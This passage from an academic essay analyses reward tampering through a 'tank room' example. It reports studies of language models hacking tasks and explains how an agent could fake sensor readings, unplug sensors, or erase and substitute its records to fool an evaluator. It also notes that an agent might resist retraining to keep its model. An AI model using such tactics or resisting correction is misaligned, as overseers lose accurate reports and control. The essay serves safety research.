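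There is some evidence that language models behave roughly as the condition predicts, although most of it concerns reward hacking in general, in which a model scores well through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted exploits in text-based games and recorded when models used them. In one experiment, five models played Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle at five levels of difficulty. Wordle, for example, allowed six guesses at the easiest level and two at the hardest. For most models and games, the share of runs with a hack rose steadily with difficulty. Another experiment varied how hard it was to reach a file containing the Wordle answer. At the easiest level, the researchers told the model where the file was, and at the hardest they encrypted it and hid it among decoy folders. Models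 hacked less as the file became harder to reach. Two of them opened it every time at the easiest level and never at any other.

These results match both sides of the inequality, although reading an answer file is not the same as falsifying a sensor. Roth and colleagues also varied the stakes, in some cases telling models that their existence depended on winning. This had only a marginal effect, and the Claude and Gemini models hacked less under higher stakes. That result doesn't support the prediction about $V$, though a threat in a prompt may not change what a model is pursuing in the way a larger $V$ would.

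*BAITBENCH* (2026) tested agents on machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts. Across all tasks and models, 57.1% of the judges' verdicts on submitted solutions were "reward hacking". The rate fell as the datasets grew, which the paper attributes to honest solutions being easier to find with more data. Agents took the shortcut more often when it remained the easiest way to a high score.

Making a loophole harder to find may only delay its use. In the training experiments in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a model learned to exploit a direct hint within a few training steps. It needed more steps with each added stage of reasoning, from one to three, required to use the hint, but it reached nearly the maximum reward in every case. The cost condition accounts for this if the agent has to discover a trick only once. Suppose the agent loses 50 points working out how to fool the float,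 and 2 points for each fake after that. Faking then earns it half a point more per shift than careful work, so it recovers the 50 points after 100 shifts. A designer who relies on the agent not knowing how to tamper therefore needs to consider how many shifts it will work.

This does not show that trained models weigh the payoffs of tampering and prevention. *Breaking Bad* (2026) examines a different explanation, that repeated failure puts a model into an internal state resembling pressure. The researchers extracted a direction in the internal activity of three models from 1,774 short narratives about everyday tasks going well or badly, none of them about cheating. Activity along this direction rose as a model reported more failures. When they suppressed it moderately, the agent still regarded the tests as impossible but kept trying honest fixes for longer. Stronger suppression stopped the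 cheating, but only because the agent no longer recognised its own failures. Moderate suppression changed behaviour without changing the payoffs, which would not be expected if the agent were only comparing payoffs. The condition is therefore better for finding where tampering would have the higher payoff than for explaining why a particular model tampered.

### Causal influence diagrams

The payoff table compares only the options already listed, and the agent may find one the designer left out. Causal influence diagrams help by showing every route through which an agent's actions could affect its reward.

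A causal influence diagram is a set of nodes joined by arrows, with no loops. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) draw the agent's decisions as squares, the quantities it tries to maximise as diamonds, and everything else as circles. An arrow into a circle or diamond means that the earlier node may causally influence the later one. A dotted arrow into a square, called an information link, means that the agent knows the earlier node's value when it decides. The designer completes the model with a probability distribution for each circle and diamond, given the nodes that point to it. The agent supplies the distributions for the squares, which together are its policy.

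They use the diagrams to look for instrumental goals, which are things an agent pursues as a means to reward. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. Influencing a node can be an instrumental goal only if the node lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to its reward.

The post *incentives from a causal perspective* illustrates the ability requirement with Mr Jones, who cares about his grass and would like to control the weather. He has no instrumental incentive to control it because no path leads from his decision to the weather.

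For the tank room under the epistemic fix, two paths matter:

$$\text{action} \to \text{floor} \to \text{reading} \to \text{reward}$$

$$\text{action} \to \text{float} \to \text{reading} \to \text{reward}$$

The manager wants the agent to earn its reward through its effect on the floor. The path through the float makes tampering possible, and a full diagram would have similar paths through the log, the rule and the knowledge base.

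If the reward depended directly on the floor, the reading would affect the reward only by helping the agent decide what to do, such as when to close the valve. Everitt and colleagues point out that when every path from a node to the reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that node is to make it more informative. An agent scored on the real floor might therefore clean a sticky float, but would have no reason to tie the float down.

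### Tampering with the observation function

Everitt and colleagues apply these diagrams to reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent chooses actions to maximise its total reward, which is computed by a program called the reward function. They distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. In the tank room, rewriting the goal test would be tampering with the reward function, and tying down the ball would be tampering with its inputs.

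In their model of input tampering, the reward function cannot see the state of the world, $S_t$, at time $t$. It sees an observation,

$$O_t = O(S_t;\, \Theta^O_t)$$

where $\Theta^O_t$ describes how the observation depends on the features that matter for the task. In an ordinary model of partial observation, that relationship is fixed. Here the agent's actions can change it, which adds a path to the diagram:

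$$A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$$

The agent's action $A_1$ is meant to affect the next reward, $R_2$, by changing the state $S_2$ and, through it, the observation $O_2$. But $A_1$ also affects $R_2$ by changing the observation function, which changes $O_2$. This second path is the basis for Claim 6, that a standard RL agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with the inputs to its reward function.

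Some changes to the observation function are harmless. A robot with a camera changes what it sees whenever it turns its head. Everitt and colleagues therefore count a change as tampering only if it takes the relationship between observations and the world outside its intended range. They define this relationship in terms of task-relevant features rather than the whole state of the world. If an agent holds a picture in front of a camera, the camera still accurately shows whatever is in front of it, but the image no longer depends on what the designer cares about. Likewise, a tied-down float still correctly indicates the position of the ball, but that position no longer depends on the state of the floor.

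In one illustration, an agent moves around a small grid, pushing rocks and diamonds by walking into them. Its task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. It can see only the four squares up and to its right, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Each visit to one special square adds a fake diamond to part of its view, and each visit to another adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in view wherever the agent goes, like pictures taped to a camera lens. Adding a fifth fake clears them all. The agent gets the most reward by visiting the square that adds fake diamonds until they fill its view and then walking to the goal area, which doesn't require moving the real diamond.

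This agent is trying to make something appear, while the tank-room agent is trying to show that something did not happen. Suppose this agent must instead keep rocks out of the goal area. Under an absence goal, it can succeed by putting the cap on its lens, because it then sees no rocks. The epistemic fix requires a view of a rock-free goal area, but the agent can meet that requirement by taping a picture of one to the lens. Everitt and colleagues do not discuss this fix, but the path they describe from action to observation function to reward remains after a designer applies it.

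### What a path does and does not establish

Claim 6 uses "may" because an arrow means that one thing can depend on another, but under the actual probabilities it might not. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but never establish that one is present. *Agent Incentives* (2021), which introduced the formal version of this test, proves that its criterion is sound, meaning that there is no incentive if the diagram has no suitable path. It also proves that the criterion is complete: if there is such a path, at least one set of probabilities produces an incentive, though the probabilities in a particular tank room may not.

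The diagram for the tank room is the same whether faking lowers the agent's score by 2 points or 3, but the agent fakes in the first case and works carefully in the second. A designer needs the diagram to find the routes to reward and something like the payoff table to tell whether the agent would use them. Even then, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) notes that incentive analysis predicts behaviour only imperfectly, by assuming that the agent is smart enough to do what helps it reach its goals. Standard RL agents were smart enough to learn to tamper with their feedback in the simulations in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020).

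An agent may also need accurate readings to choose its own actions. In the basic model, the agent and the reward function share observations, so an agent that corrupts the evidence also loses accurate information. The diagram shows this effect as a path from the observation, through the agent's next action, to a later reward. Everitt and colleagues conclude that sharing observations somewhat weakens the incentive to tamper, and that giving the agent separate observations removes this restraint.

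In the tank room, the strength of the restraint depends on what else the agent needs the float for. If the agent uses the float only to avoid failing the goal test, it loses nothing by blinding itself, because the string already guarantees a pass. But suppose an unnoticed spill would also ruin the pump, losing the agent 10 points, and a working float would give enough warning to save the pump. With the ball tied down and a 40% chance of a spill, the agent expects to lose 4 points on the pump. Faking is then worth 4 points instead of 8, so careful work is better at 7.5. If the agent also has a camera pointed at the floor, it can tie down the ball and still save the pump, so faking is worth 8 again.

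## Knowledge that must be true and belief that assumes working sensors

A defender of the epistemic fix can object that a goal test accepting any recorded `-spill` is a poor version of the fix. If the goal required factive knowledge, tampering could never meet it, because nobody can know that a wet floor is dry.

The objection is right about what the manager asked for. But in the tank room, a program decides at the end of the shift whether the agent knew, and a program can act only on what is in its memory. A program that reads the log has the same memory after a dry shift as after a wet one with the float tied down. A definition of knowledge that applies to programs and still requires that whatever is known be true would help show how much of the manager's request such a program can enforce.

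### Knowledge as what the local state rules out

Distributed computing, the study of machines that cooperate by exchanging messages, has a definition of this kind. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) builds it from global states, which are snapshots of the whole system at one moment. A global state contains a local state for each agent, which holds the information the agent may use to choose its actions, and a state of the environment, which holds everything else. A run is a complete history, with a global state for each moment, and a system is a set of runs.

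Write $r_i(t)$ for the local state of agent $i$ at time $t$ in run $r$. The agent knows a claim $\varphi$ if $\varphi$ is true at every point of the system where the agent has the same local state. Kuznets (2024), in *Communication Modalities*, gives the condition in symbols, which with the quantifier written out is:

$$(r,t) \models K_i\varphi \iff (r',t') \models \varphi \ \text{ for all } (r',t') \text{ with } r'_i(t') = r_i(t)$$

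Anything known in this sense must be true, because the actual point is always one of the points being compared. The definition doesn't require the program to reason about possibilities. Moses notes that the program may be only ten lines long, and that its designer ascribes knowledge to it from outside by considering what its local information rules out.

What an agent knows therefore depends on which runs are in the system, as well as on its local state. In Moses's main example, each of four machines starts with a number, and machine 1 must print the largest of the four and nothing else. Machine 1 holds 75 and receives a message that machine 2 holds 100. If another machine might hold 150, machine 1 doesn't yet know that 100 is the largest. But suppose all the machines start together, messages take one tick of the clock, and each machine passes on any value larger than those it has already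 sent. If machine 1 also knows that no machine is more than three steps away, and nothing else has arrived by time 3, then it knows that 100 is the largest.

Machine 1 has learned from silence that no machine holds a number larger than 100. This is genuine knowledge because the system has no run in which a machine holds a larger number and fails to send it. If the designer adds a run in which machine 3 holds 150 but has broken down, machine 1 can observe the same silence in both runs, so it no longer knows that 100 is the largest number.

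### Four possible worlds

The same definition applies to the tank room. In a simplified model, the sensor in each shift is either working or faked, and the floor is either dry or wet. A faked sensor has its ball tied down, so it always reads "down". The evaluator is a program whose only input is the reading.

| World | Reading | Evaluator knows there was no spill | Verdict if the designer leaves out the faked worlds |
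|---|---|---|---|
| Working sensor, dry floor | down | no | known |
| Working sensor, wet floor | up | no | not known |
| Faked sensor, dry floor | down | no | known |
| Faked sensor, wet floor | down | no | known, although false |

A "down" reading is consistent with three of the four worlds, and in one of those the floor is wet. The evaluator therefore doesn't know that there was no spill, even if the sensor is working and the floor is dry. It can know that there was a spill, because only one world produces an "up" reading, and in that world the floor is wet.

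So the objection holds in this model, since tampering can't meet the factive goal, but careful work can't meet it either. With the payoffs used earlier, no option now earns a reward. After deductions, careful work and faking each score −2, unplugging scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0. The agent therefore does nothing, and the floor is wet in 40% of shifts, as often as when it faked the readings.

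If the test never passes, the designer's easiest change is to leave the faked worlds out of the model. Only the dry world then produces a "down" reading, so the program counts "there was no spill" as known when it gets that reading. This knowledge is still factive within the two-world model. But if the agent ties down the ball over a wet floor, the real situation is not one of the two worlds, and the program counts a false claim as known. This violates Thielscher's axiom that the actual state is always among those the robot considers possible.

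A designer can make this change without noticing. The rule that a full set of "float down" entries means no spill creates a two-world model, because it excludes the case where the entries are there and the floor is wet.

### Acting only on what one knows

The designer could drop the word "know" and let the program mark the goal as met only if there was no spill, but Moses argues that specifications like this still require knowledge. He calls this the Knowledge of Preconditions Principle: if $\varphi$ is a necessary condition for agent $i$ to perform an action, then $K_i\varphi$ is also a necessary condition for it.

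His example is a bank that allows its cash machines to pay only customers with enough credit. Alice has plenty of credit, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank, so it refuses to pay her. The bank's rule is about her account, not about what the machine knows. But a machine that paid her in this state would also pay a customer with no credit in the same state, which would break the rule.

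The general argument has the same form. Suppose an agent performs an action without knowing $\varphi$. By the definition of knowledge, there is a point where the agent has the same local state and $\varphi$ is false. The agent can also perform the action there, because its choice of action depends only on its local state. So $\varphi$ was not a necessary condition for the action.

For the tank room, this implies that a program that marks the goal as met only for dry shifts must know that those shifts were dry. In the four-world model, a program that reads only the float never knows this, so it must either never mark the goal as met or mark it as met for some wet shifts. Rewording the specification won't give it another option. Moses extends the principle to a legal system that jails only the guilty, where the judge or jury would have to know that the defendant committed the crime. Real courts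 instead accept some risk of error, and a designer who sets a probability threshold does something similar.

### A brain in a vat

The four-world model describes one crude sensor, which leaves open whether a better-designed system could avoid the problem. *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuznets, Prosperi and colleagues, 2019) gives a much more general result about agents that may be faulty. In distributed computing, a byzantine agent is one that may depart from its instructions in any way. In the paper's framework, it may also perceive events that never happened. Each real event has a fake counterpart, and the agent records the two identically. The agent may also misremember its own actions, either by recording something other than what it did or by recording nothing.

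Their theorem covers systems in which at least one agent may become faulty. It states that an agent $i$ in such a system can never know that a particular event $o$ really occurred, and can never know that it is itself working correctly:

$$\neg K_i\,\overline{occurred}(o) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \neg K_i\,correct_i$$

The bar means that the event occurred in reality and not just in an agent's records. The theorem has three further conditions. Agent $i$ must be "gullible", meaning that in any round the environment can replace its real events with faults of any kind. Every other agent must be "delayable", meaning that the environment can make it skip a round. Any finite beginning of a run must also have a continuation that the system allows. The result holds even for runs in which every agent works perfectly, because the possibility of a fault is enough.

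The proof formalises the thought experiment of a brain in a vat, whose experiences are all artificial. For any moment in any run, it constructs a second run in which agent $i$ has been faulty from the start and its entire history up to that moment is fake, while the other agents never leave their initial states. Agent $i$ has the same local state in both runs at that moment, but none of the events it recorded took place in the second run. It therefore doesn't know in the first run that they did.

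Accurate clocks don't remove the problem. Schlögl, Schmid and Kuznets (2020), in *The Persistence of False Memory*, prove the result for agents that act in step with a shared clock, and add that such an agent can't know whether any other agent is faulty or correct. They then consider a stricter arrangement in which every correct agent messages every other agent in each round, and the messages arrive in the same round. The original construction fails here because the faulty agent's messages would reach the others and disturb them. Schlögl and colleagues repair it by making those messages imaginary too, so that the agent remembers sending them but sent nothing. A clock does help in other ways. For example, an agent that assumes it is working correctly can work out how many rounds have passed.

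These theorems are about knowing that something happened, whereas an avoidance goal is about something that did not happen. To show that an agent doesn't know there was no spill, we need a run in which a spill happened but the agent has the records of a dry shift, such as the world with a faked sensor and a wet floor. The brain-in-a-vat run can't show this, because nothing happens in it, so "there was no spill" is true. The claim that the evaluator can't know there was no spill therefore comes from the four-world model, not from the theorems. Kuznets and colleagues do remark that one byzantine agent in a chain of messages could manufacture evidence for false negatives as well as false positives.

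Agents in this framework can still know what they have perceived. The claim "my history contains a 'float down' event" is about the agent's local state, so it is true at every point where that state is the same. Kuznets and colleagues prove that such claims can always serve as conditions for action, but note that the perceptions may be unreliable. A program that looks for `-spill` in a knowledge base uses this kind of condition, since it checks its own records.

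### Belief relative to a working sensor

If agents can't know that events occurred, the Knowledge of Preconditions Principle seems to leave them unable to react to anything. Kuznets describes a way out, which he traces to earlier work by Moses. The agent acts on something weaker than knowledge, defined as

$$B_i\varphi = K_i(correct_i \to \varphi)$$

The agent believes $\varphi$ if it knows that $\varphi$ is true whenever it is working correctly. Moses and Shoham (1993) developed this approach in *Belief as Defeasible Knowledge*. They reject the slogan that knowledge is justified true belief and instead define belief as knowledge relative to assumptions.

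In the tank room, sensor-relative belief assumes that the sensor is working, so believing "no spill" means $K(working \to no\ spill)$. After a "down" reading, three worlds are possible. In two of them the sensor is faked, so the conditional is true whether or not the floor is dry. In the third the sensor works and the floor is dry, so the conditional is also true. The evaluator therefore believes that there was no spill after a "down" reading, but not after an "up" reading. An honest agent with a dry floor can now meet the goal, which it could not do when the goal required knowledge.

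Belief of this kind can be false, but not if the agent is correct. Two of the axioms that Kuznets lists are

$$correct_i \to (B_i\varphi \to \varphi) \qquad \text{and} \qquad B_i\,correct_i$$

According to the first, whatever a correct agent believes is true. This is enough for most purposes in distributed computing, where a specification typically restricts only the correct agents. If a correct agent acts only when it believes $\varphi$, it acts only when $\varphi$ is true, and the designers have already allowed for faulty agents doing anything. They can do this because they assume a limit on the number of faulty agents. For many tasks, a system that must tolerate $f$ faulty agents needs at least $2f+1$ or $3f+1$ agents in total.

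The tank-room manager can't make the same allowance, because she has one agent and it can choose whether its sensor is faulty. A guarantee that beliefs are true when the sensor works doesn't cover shifts when the agent has tied down the ball. In the four-world model, when the sensor is faked and the floor is wet, the evaluator also believes there was no spill, so making the goal achievable for an honest agent also makes it achievable by tampering.

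The papers on byzantine agents do not discuss agents that cause their own faults to earn a reward. In Kuznets and colleagues' framework, the environment controls all faults, including those that represent malice. Their results establish which situations an agent can't tell apart. The idea that an agent rewarded for reaching one of those situations might instead bring about another that is easier to reach is a further inference.

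### When the agent knows its sensor is broken

Another weakness of sensor-relative belief is that an agent that knows its sensor is broken holds contradictory beliefs. The conditional "if the sensor is working, there was no spill" is true whenever the sensor isn't working, whether or not anything spilled. The agent knows that this conditional is true, so by definition it believes there was no spill. By the same reasoning, it also believes there was a spill. The second axiom also implies that the agent believes it is working correctly when it knows it isn't.

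This matters only if an agent can find out that something is wrong with it, which the brain-in-a-vat results don't rule out. Schlögl and colleagues point out that an agent can sometimes learn of its own fault, for instance if its history contains an action that its instructions didn't prescribe. This is easier in the tank room, because an agent that unplugged the sensor may remember doing so.

Suppose the evaluator is the agent at the end of the shift, with the log and its own memory. If the goal is sensor-relative belief, the agent can meet it by unplugging the sensor. Because it then knows that the sensor is unplugged, it believes, in the defined sense, that there was no spill, even though it doesn't know whether there was one. The payoffs are the same as under the absence goal, so the agent unplugs the sensor despite this version of the epistemic fix.

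Requiring the evaluator to know that the sensor is working would be too strong a condition. An evaluator that knew this, and knew that a working sensor implies no spill, would have factive knowledge of no spill, which is impossible in the four-world model. Schlögl and Schmid (2023), in *A Sufficient Condition for Gaining Belief in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems*, describe the same asymmetry for agents without a shared clock, where there is no reliable way to detect that an agent is correct but it is sometimes possible to detect that one is faulty.

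The condition that a designer can use is therefore that the evaluator does *not* know the sensor is broken:

$$K(working \to no\ spill) \;\wedge\; \neg K(\neg working)$$

This is one of many possible refinements. Moses and Shoham offer several related definitions of belief relative to assumptions. The table applies the three requirements to an evaluator that has the log and the agent's memory, on the assumption that a blank log always means the sensor wasn't working.

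| What happened | What the evaluator has | Knows there was no spill | Sensor-relative belief | With the extra condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor, working sensor | dry readings | no | met | met |
| Wet floor, working sensor | "float up" entries | no | not met | not met |
| Wet floor, unplugged sensor | blank log | no | met | not met |
| Wet floor, ball tied down, agent remembers | dry readings and a memory of the string | no | met | not met |
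| Wet floor, ball tied down, memory erased | dry readings | no | met | met |

The extra condition fully solves the problem of unplugging, because even if the agent erased its memory of pulling the plug, the evaluator could still tell from the blank log that the sensor was off. It also works against an agent that ties down the ball and remembers doing so. But if the agent ties down the ball and then erases its record of that, the evaluator ends up in the same local state as after an honest dry shift. Under these definitions, what an agent knows or believes depends only on its local state and the set of runs, so no further condition on the evaluator's knowledge or beliefs could distinguish the two shifts. The designer would have to give the evaluator different evidence, such as readings from several sensors, or keep the agent away from the float or its own records.

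The extra condition may still be worth having, because it makes tampering more work. If erasing the record lowers the agent's score by $e$ points, tampering earns $8 - e$ points, compared with 7.5 for careful work. The agent will work carefully if $e$ is more than half a point.

Erasing may well take less effort than that, since the agent could need to delete only one line. But a careless deletion can expose the agent. If the agent is instructed to act every minute and its history has a three-minute gap, the evaluator can infer that something went wrong. A substitution is harder to notice. In Kuznets and colleagues' framework, an agent can perform one action while its history shows another, so it might tie down the float during a scheduled cleaning and leave only "cleaned the float" in its records.

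If the evaluator is the manager, the agent needn't erase anything, because she never had a record of the string. If she relies on the agent's report instead of the log, she has even less to go on. Kuznets argues that a message saying $\varphi$ from an agent that may be faulty conveys only what he calls "hope":

$$H_i\varphi = correct_i \to B_i\varphi$$

The manager learns that if the agent is working correctly, it believes there was no spill. This conditional is true of every faulty agent, whatever it reports. Schlögl and Schmid study when a recipient can move from the conditional to believing $\varphi$ itself, and their method uses reports from several agents.

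### Stopping when the goal seems achieved

A similar gap between believing in success and succeeding appears in research on how agents commit to goals. In belief-desire-intention (BDI) designs, an agent has beliefs about the world, goals chosen from its desires, and intentions, which are the courses of action it has committed to. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) discusses an earlier formalism by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, in which a "fanatically committed" agent keeps a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or that the goal is unachievable. Under a stricter policy, called blind commitment, the agent stops only when it believes it has succeeded.

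Either way, a belief is what ends the agent's efforts. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent believes a claim if the claim is true in all of its "belief-accessible" worlds, the ones it regards as possible. The definition by itself doesn't guarantee that the actual world is one of them. If a blindly committed agent has stopped trying to keep the floor dry, it follows that the agent believed it had succeeded. To conclude that the floor was in fact dry, one needs the further premise that its beliefs are true:

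$$BEL(\varphi) \to \varphi$$

A tied-down float can make this premise false. An agent whose goal is a dry floor has no reason to tie the float down, although it may stop too early if someone else has. It plans to keep the floor dry and uses its beliefs to judge whether its plans worked. If the designer instead makes the goal a belief that the floor is dry, the agent will plan to produce that belief.

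Such an agent need not care about the floor, even if it is convinced that its beliefs are always accurate. Rao and Georgeff want agents not to be committed to unwanted side effects. In their example, someone who believes that having a tooth filled always hurts intends to have it filled without intending to suffer pain. In the same way, an agent could intend to believe that the floor is dry without having a dry floor as a goal, even if it is sure that the floor would be dry whenever it believed so.

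This would change if the goal were factive knowledge, meaning that the agent can know only what is true. Rao and Georgeff treat a claim as a goal if it is true in all the worlds the agent desires, so an agent with the goal of knowing that the floor is dry would also have the goal of a dry floor. But if the agent will have only the float reading to go on, nothing can achieve the goal of knowing in the four-world model. Rao and Georgeff require an agent to believe that its goals are achievable, and a fanatically committed agent drops a goal once it believes otherwise. An agent of either kind that understood the model would abandon the goal of knowing there was no spill, and would lose any reason that goal had given it to watch the valve.

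## Scoring the agent by what its own model believes

An agent that ties down the float knows why the readings are dry, so they shouldn't convince it that the floor is dry. A designer could use this by scoring the agent on its own belief that the floor is dry, computed with a model that accounts for the agent's actions. If tying down the float doesn't raise that belief, it doesn't raise the score, and the epistemic fix no longer rewards false evidence. This is the best argument against the claim that the fix encourages tampering. Researchers developed it in response to an imaginary device called the delusion box.

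### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, describe a box that sits between an agent and the world and can change what the agent observes. The agent writes the box's program as part of each action. If the world sends the observation $o^e_t$ and the agent's action is $a_t$, the agent receives

$$o_t = d(a_t, o^e_t)$$

where $d$ stands for what the box does. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau consider four agents, all patterned on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that no real computer could run. They assume that each agent has explored enough to be confident that the box exists.

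- The reinforcement-learning agent maximises a reward that arrives as part of its observations. It programs the box to show the highest reward, 1, at every step. If it would expect an average reward of $\bar r$ without the box, it starts using the box by the time it gives the box's existence a probability above $1/(2-\bar r)$.
- The goal-seeking agent succeeds when its observations meet some condition, and prefers to succeed soon. It programs the box to show the shortest series of observations that counts as success.
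- The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It has the box produce something easy to predict.
- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. It doesn't use the box consistently, because the box would hide the world it wants to learn about.

Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments and not as full proofs.

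The tank-room agent most resembles the goal-seeking one, because a goal test that accepts any recorded `-spill` ultimately depends on observations. But Ring and Orseau point out that the reinforcement-learning agent can still reason and receive information about the world while the box feeds it a perfect reward. It can know the reward is fake and want it anyway. An agent's understanding of its own tampering therefore protects the manager only if the agent's score depends on what it concludes about the floor.

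The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box, and Ring and Orseau suggest that it may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. But it would be a poor choice for the tank room because it has no preference for a dry floor, and nothing in its goal would stop it from opening the valve to learn what happens.

### Utility computed from a model

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposed a way to give an agent a goal about the world while computing its success from what it has observed. The agent infers a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations, then computes its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise, from the state of that model. Hibbard took the idea from his own motives. He couldn't see his dogs as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen because he couldn't hear them. He judged their happiness from this mental picture,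 and since he cared about the dogs, he had a reason to avoid anything that would make it inaccurate.

Let $h$ be the agent's history, $q$ the model that best explains it, and $z$ a possible sequence of hidden states in that model. The utility of the history is

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

In the tank room, $z$ would include whether the floor was wet at each moment. If a dry shift is worth 10 and a wet one 0, then $u(h)$ is 10 times the agent's probability that the shift was dry.

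Hibbard works through two small examples. In one, the environment has three hidden on/off variables that follow a fixed pattern, usually a repeating cycle of seven steps. At each step, there is a 1% chance that one variable breaks the pattern. The agent normally observes two of the variables and scores a point whenever its action matches the third. It also has a delusion box, which lets it choose what its two observations show. The agent doesn't use the box, because it would then be unable to tell when the pattern had broken and would guess the third variable less accurately. In the other example, the agent must predict a variable that the environment resets at random every fourth step. An agent that watches the variable is right 87.5% of the time, and one that keeps using the box is right half the time.

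The result depends on including the agent's actions in the history. If utility depended only on observations, the agent couldn't take into account that it had blinded itself. Ring and Orseau's agents did compute utility from observations alone, so Hibbard's result doesn't contradict theirs. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard adds that utility must depend on everything that has happened so far, because the model does. For example, a tank-room agent that discovers at noon that the float has been stuck since morning would lower its confidence that the morning was dry.

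Hibbard acknowledges that he demonstrates the approach by example and doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents. He also notes that an agent with an accurate model of a fully predictable environment no longer needs to observe it, so it loses its reason to avoid the box. A more important difference for the tank room is that Hibbard's agents score points for being right, whichever way the hidden variable turns out, much as the omelette agent's goal is to learn *whether* an egg is bad. The tank-room agent scores only if it concludes that there was no spill. Anyone arguing that it won't tamper has to explain why it couldn't steer itself towards that conclusion.

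The designer also has to tell the agent which part of its model to care about before the agent has learned the model. Hibbard suggests supplying a description, such as text or images, for the agent to match against whatever it learns. He warns that the description may match nothing. It could also match the wrong thing. If the description of a dry shift fits the position of the ball better than the state of the floor, the agent can achieve its goal by using string to control the ball's position, even with a perfectly accurate model.

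Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar point in general terms. A utility function that depends on the state of the world can still reward self-delusion, because the state includes any delusion the agent has set up. Their example is a utility function that assigns value based on the reward signal after the delusion has altered it, so its value is highest in states where the delusion holds the signal at 1. They note that Hibbard considers his own functions different in spirit from theirs.

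### Belief-based rewards

Everitt and colleagues turn Hibbard's proposal into a remedy for tampering with the inputs to a reward function, the problem behind their Claim 6. The reward function receives the agent's belief state instead of its raw observations. A belief state summarises what the agent has inferred so far, for example as a probability for each possible state of the floor. The agent updates it according to

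$$P(B_{t+1} \mid B_t, A_t, O_{t+1}, \Theta^{PM})$$

where $B_t$ is the old belief state, $A_t$ the action, $O_{t+1}$ the new observation, and $\Theta^{PM}$ the agent's predictive model. Because the action is one of the inputs, a "down" reading can lead to one belief if the agent left the float alone and to another if it tied the float down.

Suppose the tank-room agent meets its goal if it ends the shift with a belief of at least 0.9 that there was no spill. As before, the floor stays dry with probability 0.6 if the agent takes no precautions. If the agent ties down the ball, its model predicts a "down" reading whether the floor is wet or dry, so Bayes' rule gives

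$$P(dry \mid down, tied) = \frac{1 \times 0.6}{1 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.4} = 0.6$$

The agent fails the test and wastes 2 points of effort. The first row below adds this scoring method to the earlier payoffs, and the second shows the result if the program that computes the belief has no information about the string.

| How the designer scores the goal | Careful work | Doing nothing | Unplugging the sensor | Faking a dry reading |
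|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief of at least 0.9, with a record of what the agent did | **7.5** | 6 | −1 | −2 |
| Belief of at least 0.9, held by a later evaluator with no record of the faking | 7.5 | 6 | −1 | **8** |

With the record, faking drops from the best option to the worst, and the agent does the careful work. Without it, faking is worth 8, the same as when any recorded `-spill` was enough. The two rows use the same threshold and sensor and differ only in whether the string is part of the evidence.

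### When the model itself can change

The agent's predictive model may change during use, either because engineers train it further or because the agent tampers with it. A reward function that takes belief states as input can then give the wrong rewards even if nothing in the tank room has changed. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a model represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1). A new model might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9), and a reward function designed for the old format would reward the opposite behaviour.

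What the agent does about this depends on how it plans. A TI-considering agent (TI stands for time inconsistency) takes into account that its later self will act on whatever model it has then. Such an agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its present model (Claim 8). A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present model would keep choosing its actions. It has no instrumental goal to influence its future models, provided it also assumes that its later self won't treat those models as information about the world (Claim 9).

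Both claims assume that the reward function stays fixed. Otherwise, a TI-considering agent could let its model change and alter the reward function to match. The claims also assume that the model is private, meaning that the model and the agent's beliefs affect the outside world only through the agent's actions. This assumption would fail in the tank room if the manager could read the agent's beliefs and sent a cleaner whenever the agent thought a spill was likely. The agent could then have a reason to change its model to summon the cleaner or keep him away.

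The difference between the two kinds of agent would matter if engineers found that the model didn't cover tied-down floats and wanted to retrain it. A TI-considering agent might resist, since its retrained self could behave in ways its current model scores badly. A TI-ignoring agent would have no reason to resist, but also no reason to protect its model from accidental damage. Everitt and colleagues describe the same trade-off for changes to the reward function.

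Claim 9 concerns tampering with the model. Ruling out tampering with the float requires further conditions. Everitt and colleagues say that belief-based rewards solve the problem only if the reward function can accurately infer from the belief state whether the agent has completed its task. If it can't, the agent may find a belief state that the reward function wrongly scores as success. This could be a serious difficulty when the belief state is the internal state of a neural network, where no labels show which numbers refer to the floor. A stable model helps because the numbers keep the same meaning, so they can be interpreted, at least in principle.

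The agent's observations must also be able to reveal the outcome. A belief state can't contain information that was never in the history of actions and observations. If engineers train the model to predict observations, keeping track of the floor improves its predictions only if the state of the floor could affect something the agent might later observe. In Everitt and colleagues' grid of rocks and diamonds, the agent can clear the fake diamonds from its view and see the real ones again, so a model must represent where the real ones are to predict well. In the tank room, a spill might leave a damp patch that a camera picks up the next morning. If spilled liquid always drained away without a trace, a model could predict every future observation without representing the spill.

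### Why faking does not raise expected belief

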